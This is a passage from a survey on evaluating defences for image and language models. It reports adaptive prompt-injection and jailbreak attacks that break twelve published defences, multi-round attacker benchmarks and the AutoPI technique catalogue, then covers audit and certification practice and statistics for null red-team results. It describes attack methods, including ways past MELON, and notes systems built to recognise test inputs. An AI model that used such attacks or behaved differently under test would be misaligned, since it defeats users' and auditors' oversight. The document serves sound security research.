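No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Evaluators still want an automatic test, because it takes little effort and can be applied to every defence in the same way. For images they commonly use AutoAttack, the fixed bundle of four attacks. Scionis and colleagues instead build bundles that use a set number of queries to the model. Their procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the result most per extra query. In tests that limited the total change to a picture, these bundles matched or beat AutoAttack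 on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. But the attacks they draw on are general-purpose and mostly follow gradients, so a new form of masking could defeat many of them at once.

Adversarial training remains the main image defence that withstands adaptive attacks. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to larger models, and that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for systems that handle both images and text.

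### Twelve defences for language models

Adapting attacks to a defence is harder to automate for language models than for image models. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word, so gradients are an unreliable guide. Developers often tested new defences against fixed collections of known attack texts instead. Image research had been at roughly the same stage a decade earlier.

Many of these defences concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's purpose. The danger is greatest for agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending messages or deleting files. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that bypassed all eight agent defences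 tested, with success rates above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues released a larger study in October 2025 and took it to the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They selected twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence they chose the methods they thought most likely to work, from four families:

- A gradient attack swaps words in the prompt according to the model's gradients. They used it on only one defence.
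- A reinforcement learning attack trains a model to write attacks. The model gets five tries in a session and sees the target's reply and a score after each, and the training then favours whatever scored well.
- A search attack keeps a pool of promising texts and asks a language model to improve on them, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

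The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. The "fixed attack" is a standard text supplied with AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. A dash marks a defence that was tested on other tasks. Where a defence tested on AgentDojo protects a separate model, that model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type of defence | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
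| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 30% | 100% |
| Added instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% (as its developers reported) | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
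| | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 0% | 89% |
| | Data Sentinel | – | all cases tested |

A low success rate for the fixed attack did not show that a model was safe. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 0% of cases and the search attack in 75%.

PIGuard was the most effective filter, and the search succeeded only 49% to 64% of the time against other models it protected. But it also blocked so much legitimate work that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its modest advantage if its owner tuned it to raise fewer false alarms. Many successful injections looked like routine business notes, and a filter can hardly reject these without also rejecting genuine notes.

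Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs, since the action must then have come from the material the agent read. With Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks that used no knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker also had a full description of the defence.

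The rows do not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test as far as they could, so Circuit Breakers faced harmful requests from users while PIGuard faced injections into office tasks. Each figure also covers only one added defence. The team writes that its attacks got past combinations of filters too, but a system with several independent layers would need its own test. The team also left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because injections were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

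### People against automated search

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a defence and a model. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them after 800 queries.

Much of that gap comes from the number of attempts. Up to about 500 people worked independently on a scenario, while the search ran only once. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have done much better, because results varied widely between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. In nearly a third of the scenarios, people found a way in where the search had failed, but the contest does not show that a typical human attacker beats a program.

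The contest results look more reassuring if one counts submissions instead of scenarios. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded. An attacker needs only one success, so it would be misleading to report that figure as near-perfect protection. Rates per submission are also unreliable because the prizes went to the shortest working text, so a contestant who had already succeeded would keep submitting trimmed versions. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it, but the filter is unlikely to have helped attackers that much.

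### Whether such attackers are realistic

Real attackers have limited budgets, and a company may suspend an account after a run of suspicious requests. A defence may therefore stop them even if, as critics can object, no defence would survive an attacker with unlimited money and patience.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the tester. Defences with cryptographic hardness can still hold under this assumption.

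Their results also weaken the objection because the attackers seldom needed the full budget. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The information given to the attacker was arguably more generous than the budget. Against the filters, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product might never reveal. Contestants had less feedback and still succeeded. The objection does hold against reading these percentages as forecasts. A 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign in the laboratory doesn't mean that 96% of real attacks would succeed, since most real attackers make less effort, but it does refute the claim that the defence stops attackers who try.

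### Learning over several rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark listed at that year's ICML conference, isolates the effect of repeated attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model does a job, such as reviewing a paper or drafting replies to customers, and an attacker controls part of what it reads. Three models took turns as attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see all earlier replies and whether each attempt had succeeded, while the defender began every round afresh. Each pairing played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests.

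| Share of contests the attacker won | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only, all attackers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Up to 15 rounds, all attackers | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| Up to 15 rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 attacking | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| Up to 15 rounds, GPT-5.4 attacking | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Up to 15 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro attacking | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

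A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. Success was still rising at round 15, a limit that Jain and colleagues chose to save computing costs, so the second row is not a ceiling either. (Their earlier summary for the conference, Jain and colleagues, gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

More attempts would help even an attacker who learned nothing from them, because each one might succeed by luck. To separate this effect from learning, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios in which every attacker had 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none. The numbers are small, but chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap.

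Giving the defender memory had the opposite effect. In another set of contests, attackers won 57.4% of the time when the defender started afresh each round and 31.5% when it remembered the conversation. A company can't rely on this protection, because an attacker can often open a new session.

The result also depended heavily on the attacking model. In one scenario, the attacker writes an author's rebuttal meant to trick the reviewer into accepting a paper. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reviewer and 20 contests per attacker, Gemini won 15, Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 and GPT-5.4 won none. An auditor who used only GPT-5.4 would therefore have missed the reviewer's weakness. The attackers' results may differ partly because language models sometimes refuse to write attacks, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge limits what their benchmark can find.

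They recommend pooling attackers and report that three together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts as the best one alone. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three attackers took part in three times as many contests. Every winning text was worded differently, so the pooled count equals the total number of wins. The rebuttal scenario is better evidence that different attackers find different weaknesses.

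Jain and colleagues took the texts from 62 successful contests and replayed them against all three models. The texts worked again in 67.2% of trials on the original target, but in only 11.8% on the other two models. Testing a new model with attacks that worked on an older one may therefore make the new model look safer than it is.

### When an adaptive search misses a technique that works

An adaptive test can also understate what an attacker could do. Google DeepMind tried adaptive attacks on the defences of Gemini 2.0, and SecurityWeek reported that adapting to the defence raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight, a better attack may not have existed, or the search may have failed to find it, and it is impossible to tell which from the success rate alone.

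In a later result from the same company, an attacker's search clearly missed a stronger technique that it was free to use. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites the result from the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. A general adaptive attacker, free to use any technique, had 150 attempts at each of a set of scenarios and broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of them. An attacker limited to one technique, disguising the injected text as part of the conversation's own format, broke it in 64%.

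The general attacker could also have used that technique, so with a perfect search it would have reached at least the confined attacker's 64%. The test therefore understated its potential by at least 24 points. As with the two attacks on the Android malware detector, the difference came from the search. A search that rewards success tends to return to whatever worked before, and it may drop a technique after a few poor attempts.

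Damianakis and Psounis designed their program AutoPI, published in November 2026, to avoid this. It works through a catalogue of 34 injection techniques, divided into 132 types. In each scenario it writes one injection of every type, then revises the failures using comments from a judge model, and stops when an injection succeeds. They compared it with three recent adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. AutoPI succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, and none of the other attackers succeeded with more than 22.

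This version of AutoPI covered a wider range of attacks but succeeded less often than a rival method trained by reinforcement learning. With equal computing power, AutoPI broke 42.9% of the scenarios and the rival broke 84.1%. Over 99% of the rival's successful attacks included a claim of authority. An auditor who looked only at the success rate would prefer the rival, but a developer who trained a model to resist its attacks would learn mostly about one kind. An auditor has reason to run both methods because each found attacks the other missed.

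No single run of any attacker broke more than 6.2% of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model in the study. The fixed text alone broke 4.1%, so hundreds of adaptive attempts added only two scenarios. These low rates may well reflect real progress in training models to resist injection. They may also reflect the attackers' limits, since AutoPI used a mid-sized open model to write its injections, and the confined attack on Gemini 3.8 Flash shows how much a general search can miss.

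Working through a catalogue doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a catalogue lists only known techniques. AutoPI tries one type of injection at a time, although real attackers often combine several. It leaves out attacks hidden in images or sound, as well as strings of characters that a program optimises using a model's gradients. Its coverage score includes only catalogued techniques, so a test could cover all 34 and still miss one that an attacker invents later.

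## How auditors test and certify machine learning components

A security auditor has to reach a verdict after trying only some of the possible attacks. Suppose an app store asks an outside auditor to certify the hardened Android malware detector, which the APG attack evaded 7.8% of the time and a newer attack evaded 77.4% of the time. The steps of this hypothetical audit follow published guidance, but each step can miss an attacker who is not on the auditor's list.

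### Agreeing on the scope and the threat model

The auditor and the app store first agree on what the audit will cover. Much of the technical guidance comes from *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024), a report by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The report covers only machine learning components on their own, though ETSI says testers also need to check how a component works with the rest of its system.

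The malware detector classifies an app by features that a separate program extracts from the app's code. If malware can hide code from that program, the detector never receives evidence of that code, and an audit of the detector alone would miss the attack.

Some qualities of a system are also much easier to audit than others. In *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) proposed a "certification readiness matrix" to record these differences. Germany's information security office (BSI), the TÜV association of testing companies and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI published the paper. The matrix's rows are stages in a system's life, and its columns are seven qualities, including security against attack, robustness to natural variation, and traceability (having records of how the developer built the system). Each cell gets a score from 0, if nobody can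 audit that quality at that stage, to 10, if auditors can check it fully.

The team set the first scores by intuition after a workshop, giving each cell the highest score from any of ten talks. The matrix therefore gave a rough picture of the best practice of the time. Traceability and risk management scored well, while security and robustness were among the areas that needed the most work. The app store's auditor could easily confirm that the company kept records of its training data, but would have much weaker tools for testing whether the detector resists attack.

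Auditors can base their threat model on the taxonomy NIST published in 2025, which classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make its outputs wrong, extract private information or, with generative models, use the model for a forbidden purpose. The taxonomy gives auditors and developers a common vocabulary, but it doesn't set a standard for passing an audit.

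In this audit, the two sides agree to use the threat model of the original experiments, including the supply of 3,143 gadgets. Their agreement does not cover attackers with new gadgets, which proved very effective in those experiments.

A standard's definition can leave a similar gap. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European cybersecurity standard from May 2026, defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected one. An app with many added gadgets may differ greatly from the original, and a jailbreak need not resemble any typical prompt. The draft defines prompt injection separately, but a developer who tested only for adversarial examples in this narrow sense would skip many practical attacks.

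### Black-box and white-box audits

The auditor then needs access to the detector. A black-box audit requires only a way to submit inputs, but a white-box audit requires the developer to provide the model itself, and perhaps its code, training data and a description of its defences.

White-box access, which includes access to a model's weights, greatly reduces the computation needed to search for attacks. Take an image classifier for colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each made up of $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ numbers. With the weights, an auditor can use one gradient calculation to find how the loss responds to a change in each number. Without them, the auditor can change one number at a time and compare the scores, which takes 3,073 queries for a single step of the attack. A limit of 10,000 queries allows three steps, and for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels it would not allow even one.

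Practical black-box attacks use fewer resources than this. ETSI describes some that estimate the gradient, others that search randomly near the original input, and others that attack a substitute model and apply the results to the target. But an auditor who uses them still gets a less thorough search for the same money, so a failed black-box attack is weaker evidence of robustness.

Information about the defence helps auditors too, as it helped the attackers who broke MELON. An auditor who knows which attacks the developer used in training can also choose different ones, instead of unknowingly repeating the developer's tests.

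Berghoff and colleagues describe how an attacker with only black-box access might query a model until they can rebuild it, study the copy without restriction, and then use the resulting attacks on the original. An audit that assumes the model will remain secret gives no protection once somebody does this.

White-box audits also have limits. Gradient masking can make gradient-based attacks fail, so the auditor should also run attacks that do not use gradients. Even with full access, the auditor may not find a backdoor hidden by cryptographic means. Developers may be unwilling to hand over valuable weights, although they could let the auditor run attacks on the developers' computers.

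Chip certification is a precedent for giving evaluators more access than attackers have. Guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains how to rate attacks that evaluators develop using "open samples", which are test devices whose secrets the evaluator knows.

### Choosing the attacks

ETSI lists twenty ways to generate adversarial inputs. Twelve need full knowledge of the model and eight need none. ETSI rates each technique on how much computing and how many queries it takes, how closely the altered inputs resemble the originals, and whether the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives. FGSM, for example, is fast but produces crude results, while the Carlini-Wagner attack is slow but produces inputs very close to the originals. An auditor with a limited budget could run FGSM on every sample and use the slower attack only on samples where FGSM fails.

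The report dates from 2024, but the attacks in the catalogue first appeared between 2013 and 2020. Most were designed for images, and none adds code to a working Android app. The auditor of the malware detector would have to look elsewhere for suitable attacks, most likely in research papers, and might well find APG but miss the newer attack.

ETSI also sees a case for building a database of attack inputs, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. Such a database would save auditors a lot of work, but it would consist of static attacks, which rarely worked on models other than their original target in the contests between language models.

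Developers can also cheat on stored tests. ETSI warns testers to make sure that a system isn't designed to recognise the test inputs and behave differently in order to pass. A developer can get much the same result unintentionally by training the model on a public collection of attacks that the auditor later uses.

The auditor should therefore spend part of the budget designing attacks for the specific component being tested. For the malware detector, this means trying other ways of searching through the gadgets.

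### Deciding when to stop

An auditor who has found no successful attack needs some rule for ending the search. In ordinary software testing, one common rule is to continue until the tests have run most of the program's code. ETSI includes similar measures for neural networks. The simplest, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's artificial neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input:

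$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{neurons that exceed the threshold at least once}}{\text{all neurons}}.$$

A finer measure divides each neuron's range of values into $k$ sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Other measures count values that fall outside the range seen in training. "Surprise adequacy" measures how much a network's internal activity on a test input differs from its activity on the training data.

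None of these measures limits what an attacker can find. In a network of 100 neurons, a single input that activates all of them gives 100% neuron coverage. But there are $2^{100}$ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, and an attack may depend on one of them. ETSI's reference list includes the 2019 paper *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Neuron coverage doesn't apply to the malware detector, because a random forest has no neurons.

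Many audits end when the allotted time runs out. The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), formalizes this practice. It defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates how much work each task should take, so that developers know the cost in advance and different laboratories put in similar effort. The drawback is that attackers can spend more time than the auditor did.

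### Scoring the results

ETSI's definition says that a component passes a test case if the tester detects no vulnerability and fails otherwise. The tester must therefore know the right answer, which is often difficult. An attack on the malware detector counts only if the disguised app still runs and does harm, so someone has to check the altered apps. Without this check, the tester may count broken apps as successful attacks. If the check is automatic and crude, the tester may discard real attacks.

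ETSI describes two methods for cases where the right answer is unknown. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two systems and investigates any disagreement. An attack that fools both systems goes unnoticed. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For instance, adding harmless, unused code to an app should not change a malware detector's verdict. This test reveals malware that the detector catches before the change but misses afterward, but not malware that it misses both times.

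The auditor then combines the individual results into one figure and compares it with the pass mark, which is again 10%. The app store could make the result look better by adding samples that are hard to disguise, so the auditor should choose the samples.

### Reporting and testing again

A useful audit report records the component's version, the threat model, the auditors' access, the attacks tried and the effort spent on each, including failed attempts. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a low attack success rate reflects a robust component or a brief test. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires documentation of vulnerabilities, threats, risks and testing, and includes a section on the events in a system's life that should lead to new tests.

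Retraining is the clearest reason to test a model again. If the app store retrains its detector every month on recent malware, the auditor's results describe a model no longer in use. ETSI notes that systems that keep learning in operation can also become less secure.

Even an unchanged component needs retesting, because attackers learn. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators of conventional products to search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed between the last search and the final version of their report. With a similar rule for machine learning, auditors would find newly published attacks but not those their inventors keep secret. An attacker may also have months to act between certification and the next audit.

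### Rating an attacker by points

Evaluators of conventional IT products can define attackers without listing attacks. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying such products, does this with a points system called attack potential. The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the criteria as standard 15408 and the evaluation method as standard 18045. In a guide to the current editions, ISO/IEC (2022) distinguishes attack-based evaluation, in which evaluators look for attacks and rate them, from specification-based evaluation, in which they check a product against detailed requirements.

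Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, gives the ranges for four of these factors. An attack gets 19 points for requiring more than six months of work, 8 for a team with several kinds of expert, 11 for critical secret information, and 10 for access that is difficult to obtain. Equipment adds at most 9 points, and an ordinary computer adds none.

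An attacker with "basic" potential could carry out an attack that scores up to 9 points in total. Attacks that score 10 to 13 require "enhanced-basic" potential, those that score 14 to 19 require "moderate" potential, and those that score 20 to 24 require "high" potential. To pass at the highest level, a product must resist every attack that scores below 25. As in cryptography, the requirement covers all attackers within a resource limit, whatever their methods.

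The table applies the system to the malware detector. It compares a team that invents the newer attack, a person who runs the same attack as a ready-made tool on a secret copy of the detector, and a person whose tool needs only black-box access.

| Factor | Inventing the attack | Ready-made tool, white-box | Ready-made tool, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a week) | 1 (under a week) |
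| Expertise | 8 (multiple experts) | 0 (layman) | 0 (layman) |
| Knowledge | 11 (critical) | 11 (critical) | 0 (public) |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) | 0 (unlimited) | 0 (unlimited) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 38 | 12 | 1 |
| Potential required | Beyond high | Enhanced-basic | Basic |

These scores are illustrative. McFadden and colleagues did not report how long their attack took to develop, and they tested their black-box attack only on detectors without adversarial training. Still, the scores show how much a rating can change while the detector stays the same. If the attack in the first column were the easiest one, the detector would pass at the highest level. Once somebody published the tool, the detector would fail at every level except the lowest.

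Evaluators can only score attacks that someone has thought of, so their evidence does not cover the unlisted attackers that the requirement includes. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security also notes that evaluators need not test potential weaknesses that they judge too hard for the attackers in question to exploit. If that judgement is wrong, they may never test the weakness that a real attacker uses.

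Learned components also fit the factors badly. Points for expertise are based on the assumption that a difficult attack needs skilled people, but language models can now write and improve attacks themselves. Points for knowledge depend on secrets staying secret, but an attacker may be able to practise on a substitute model instead. The factors leave out how often an attack works. APG gets 7.8% of malware past the detector, and an evaluator would have to decide whether that is enough to count as breaking it.

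Another difficulty is that attacks can be reused. Experts may take months to find a universal jailbreak, a prompt that works on most forbidden requests in some field, but anyone can then copy it. Smartcard evaluators partly allow for this by scoring how hard an attack is to find separately from how hard it is to repeat. For example, they give up to 7 points for the expertise needed to find it and up to 6 for that needed to repeat it. Even so, GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and lists the evaluation of software-only products as an open problem. It adds that the existing ratings hardly account for attacks with several parts.

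According to Berghoff and colleagues, in 2022 the certification standards for face and fingerprint recognition, including the Common Criteria, did not fully cover weaknesses specific to machine learning. A system that rarely accepted the wrong person in ordinary tests could still be open to adversarial attacks.

Attack potential is most useful for stating claims about learned components. An auditor can say that the lowest score of any known attack on the detector is 12 points, which gives a buyer more information than a success rate alone. To claim that no possible attack scores lower, the auditor would need evidence that the points system cannot provide.

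### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets security requirements for two groups of products. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a university place. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The app store's detector probably belongs to neither group, though its developer could follow the same standards.

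Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), what machine learning researchers call adversarial robustness comes mostly under cybersecurity in the Act, while "robustness" refers to accidental errors and faults. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" against these errors and faults but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard for attacks is lower because developers have less control over attackers than over their own systems.

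Several other terms leave auditors without a clear test:

- Systems must perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act does not define either word. Researchers often measure consistency by how little a result varies over time, and by that measure a detector that always fails against the same attack is perfectly consistent.
- Developers must address "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines them as weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. This leaves some doubt about weaknesses that a well-built model picks up from its training data.
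- The Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests individual models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that auditors must assess each component and then combine the results. That is hard to do reliably when one attack can target several components together.

The choice of accuracy measure can also change the result. Researchers often judge robustness by how much accuracy falls under attack. If one model falls from 60% to 55% and another from 95% to 80%, the first has the smaller drop, but the second still gets far more of the attacked inputs right. The Act leaves the choice of measure to the developer, and Nolte and colleagues ask for standards and official guidelines to settle it.

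Article 55 requires developers to test their models with adversarial methods and to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The accompanying text mentions attempts to get around a model's safety measures, such as jailbreaks. It is unclear whether "adequate" is a lower requirement than "appropriate" in Article 15. Nolte and colleagues point out that the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use the same word for both, which suggests that the two terms mean the same thing.

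Neither article sets a maximum attack success rate or requires proof against unlisted attackers. Developers must take account of the state of the art and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Nolte and colleagues argue that the law could not reasonably require complete protection, because nobody can anticipate every type of attack and attackers adapt to defences.

### Dates, standards and American law

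Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a developer who follows that standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards are badly behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

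The security standards are among those still missing in December 2026. CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May, with a publication date of January 2027. The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is also unfinished, and its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2027), is dated January 2027. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had called for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

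The delays helped persuade EU lawmakers to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Systems listed by use, such as those for education or employment, must comply from 2 December 2027. Those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give the same legal presumption as a standard.

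In the meantime, the ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards offers some technical help with the robustness of neural networks. The first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, which Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists as a "methodology for the use of formal methods", covers the mathematical proofs behind formal certificates.

The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, that a new Illinois law is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The audits start in 2028. How much auditors learn about attackers will depend on the access they get and on whether they attack the models themselves or mainly check the developers' procedures.

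### What an audit certification asserts

If the malware detector passes, the auditor can state that APG, with full access to a named version of the detector and using the agreed gadgets, got less than 10% of a given set of malware samples past it. This statement covers only the tests that were run, not the newer attack or attacks in general, even if the auditor is independent or the standard is official.

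A certification based on attack potential means that evaluators looked for attacks within reach of an attacker below a certain number of points and found none that worked. The certification nominally covers every such attacker, so how much confidence it deserves depends on how the evaluators searched and on what one assumes about the attacks they did not try.

Other certifications mainly assess how a developer works. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents an audit catalogue for machine learning that covers data, the choice of model and the training algorithm, and lists adversarial attacks as a threat. Berghoff and colleagues report that in 2022 auditors could use the catalogue to certify only low-risk applications. It helped them identify problems with private data and bias in an app that examines skin lesions, but doing well in those areas is not evidence that the app would resist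 someone who alters the pictures.

A harmonised standard would not make any of these statements a guarantee either. CEN-CENELEC's draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks", and a developer may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with an alternative, justifying the choice in writing. The presumption of compliance concerns the developer's legal duties, and it would remain in force when someone published an attack that broke the product. An auditor could reduce that risk by making the certification lapse as soon as any attack within the agreed threat model exceeds the pass mark.

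## What a failed attack campaign proves

If an auditor's whole campaign produces no successful attack, the component may be robust, or the auditor may have made too few attempts or the wrong kind. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure, because a successful attack may still come later. A failed campaign can still support narrower claims, and simple statistics can show how narrow.

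### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every attempt has the same unknown probability $p$ of success and that the attempts are independent. The probability that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed to operate with no deaths or complications. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to language models. If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. If it refuses all of 2,100 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14%.

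Unlike the upper limit, a best guess at the rate depends on what the auditor believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different ways of expressing ignorance can give conflicting advice. For example, two standard choices turn the same 520 refusals into estimates of 0.19% and 0.10%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever real information is available instead.

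Benchmark prompts are often not independent, because many are paraphrases of one another. Suppose the 520 prompts came from 52 templates with ten versions each, and all ten versions always succeeded or failed together. The auditor would have run only 52 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 5.6%. With a milder correlation of 0.1 within each template, a standard correction treats the 520 prompts as about 274 independent ones. Kaur calls this only a rough guide. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), from the company Bud Ecosystem, explains that this is because the correction describes how precisely a test measures an average and does not determine the probability of seeing no successes.

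An adaptive campaign has even fewer independent trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires someone to start over without using what the first expert learned. After one failed campaign, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed is 95%. After five independent failures, it is 45%.

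The bound also assumes that future attempts come from the same distribution as the test. If a model fails only on a type of prompt that almost never appears in the test, the test will probably find no failures, even if real users send that type often. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of those users were not attempting attacks, however, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

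Even under both assumptions, no finite campaign can show that the success probability is exactly zero. Suppose an attack can never break one system but breaks another once in ten million attempts on average. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves a general result which implies that, after 100,000 attempts on each, the two systems' records would differ with probability at most 1%.

### How far a null result should change the odds

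Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change an auditor's mind. Take two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and fails at a rate $p_u$, or that it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate $p_s = r\,p_u$. The likelihood ratio of a null result is the probability of seeing it from the unsafe system divided by the probability of seeing it from the acceptable one:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

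The auditor multiplies the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this number. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.073, so an auditor who started at even odds should end with a 7% probability that the system is unsafe. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. A clean result is weak evidence about rare failures because an unsafe system would probably have produced it too.

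To make a null result multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less, the auditor needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\big[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

independent prompts. The table gives Kaur's results for $r=0.5$, which means that the acceptable system fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Failure rate of the unsafe system | Prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
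|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

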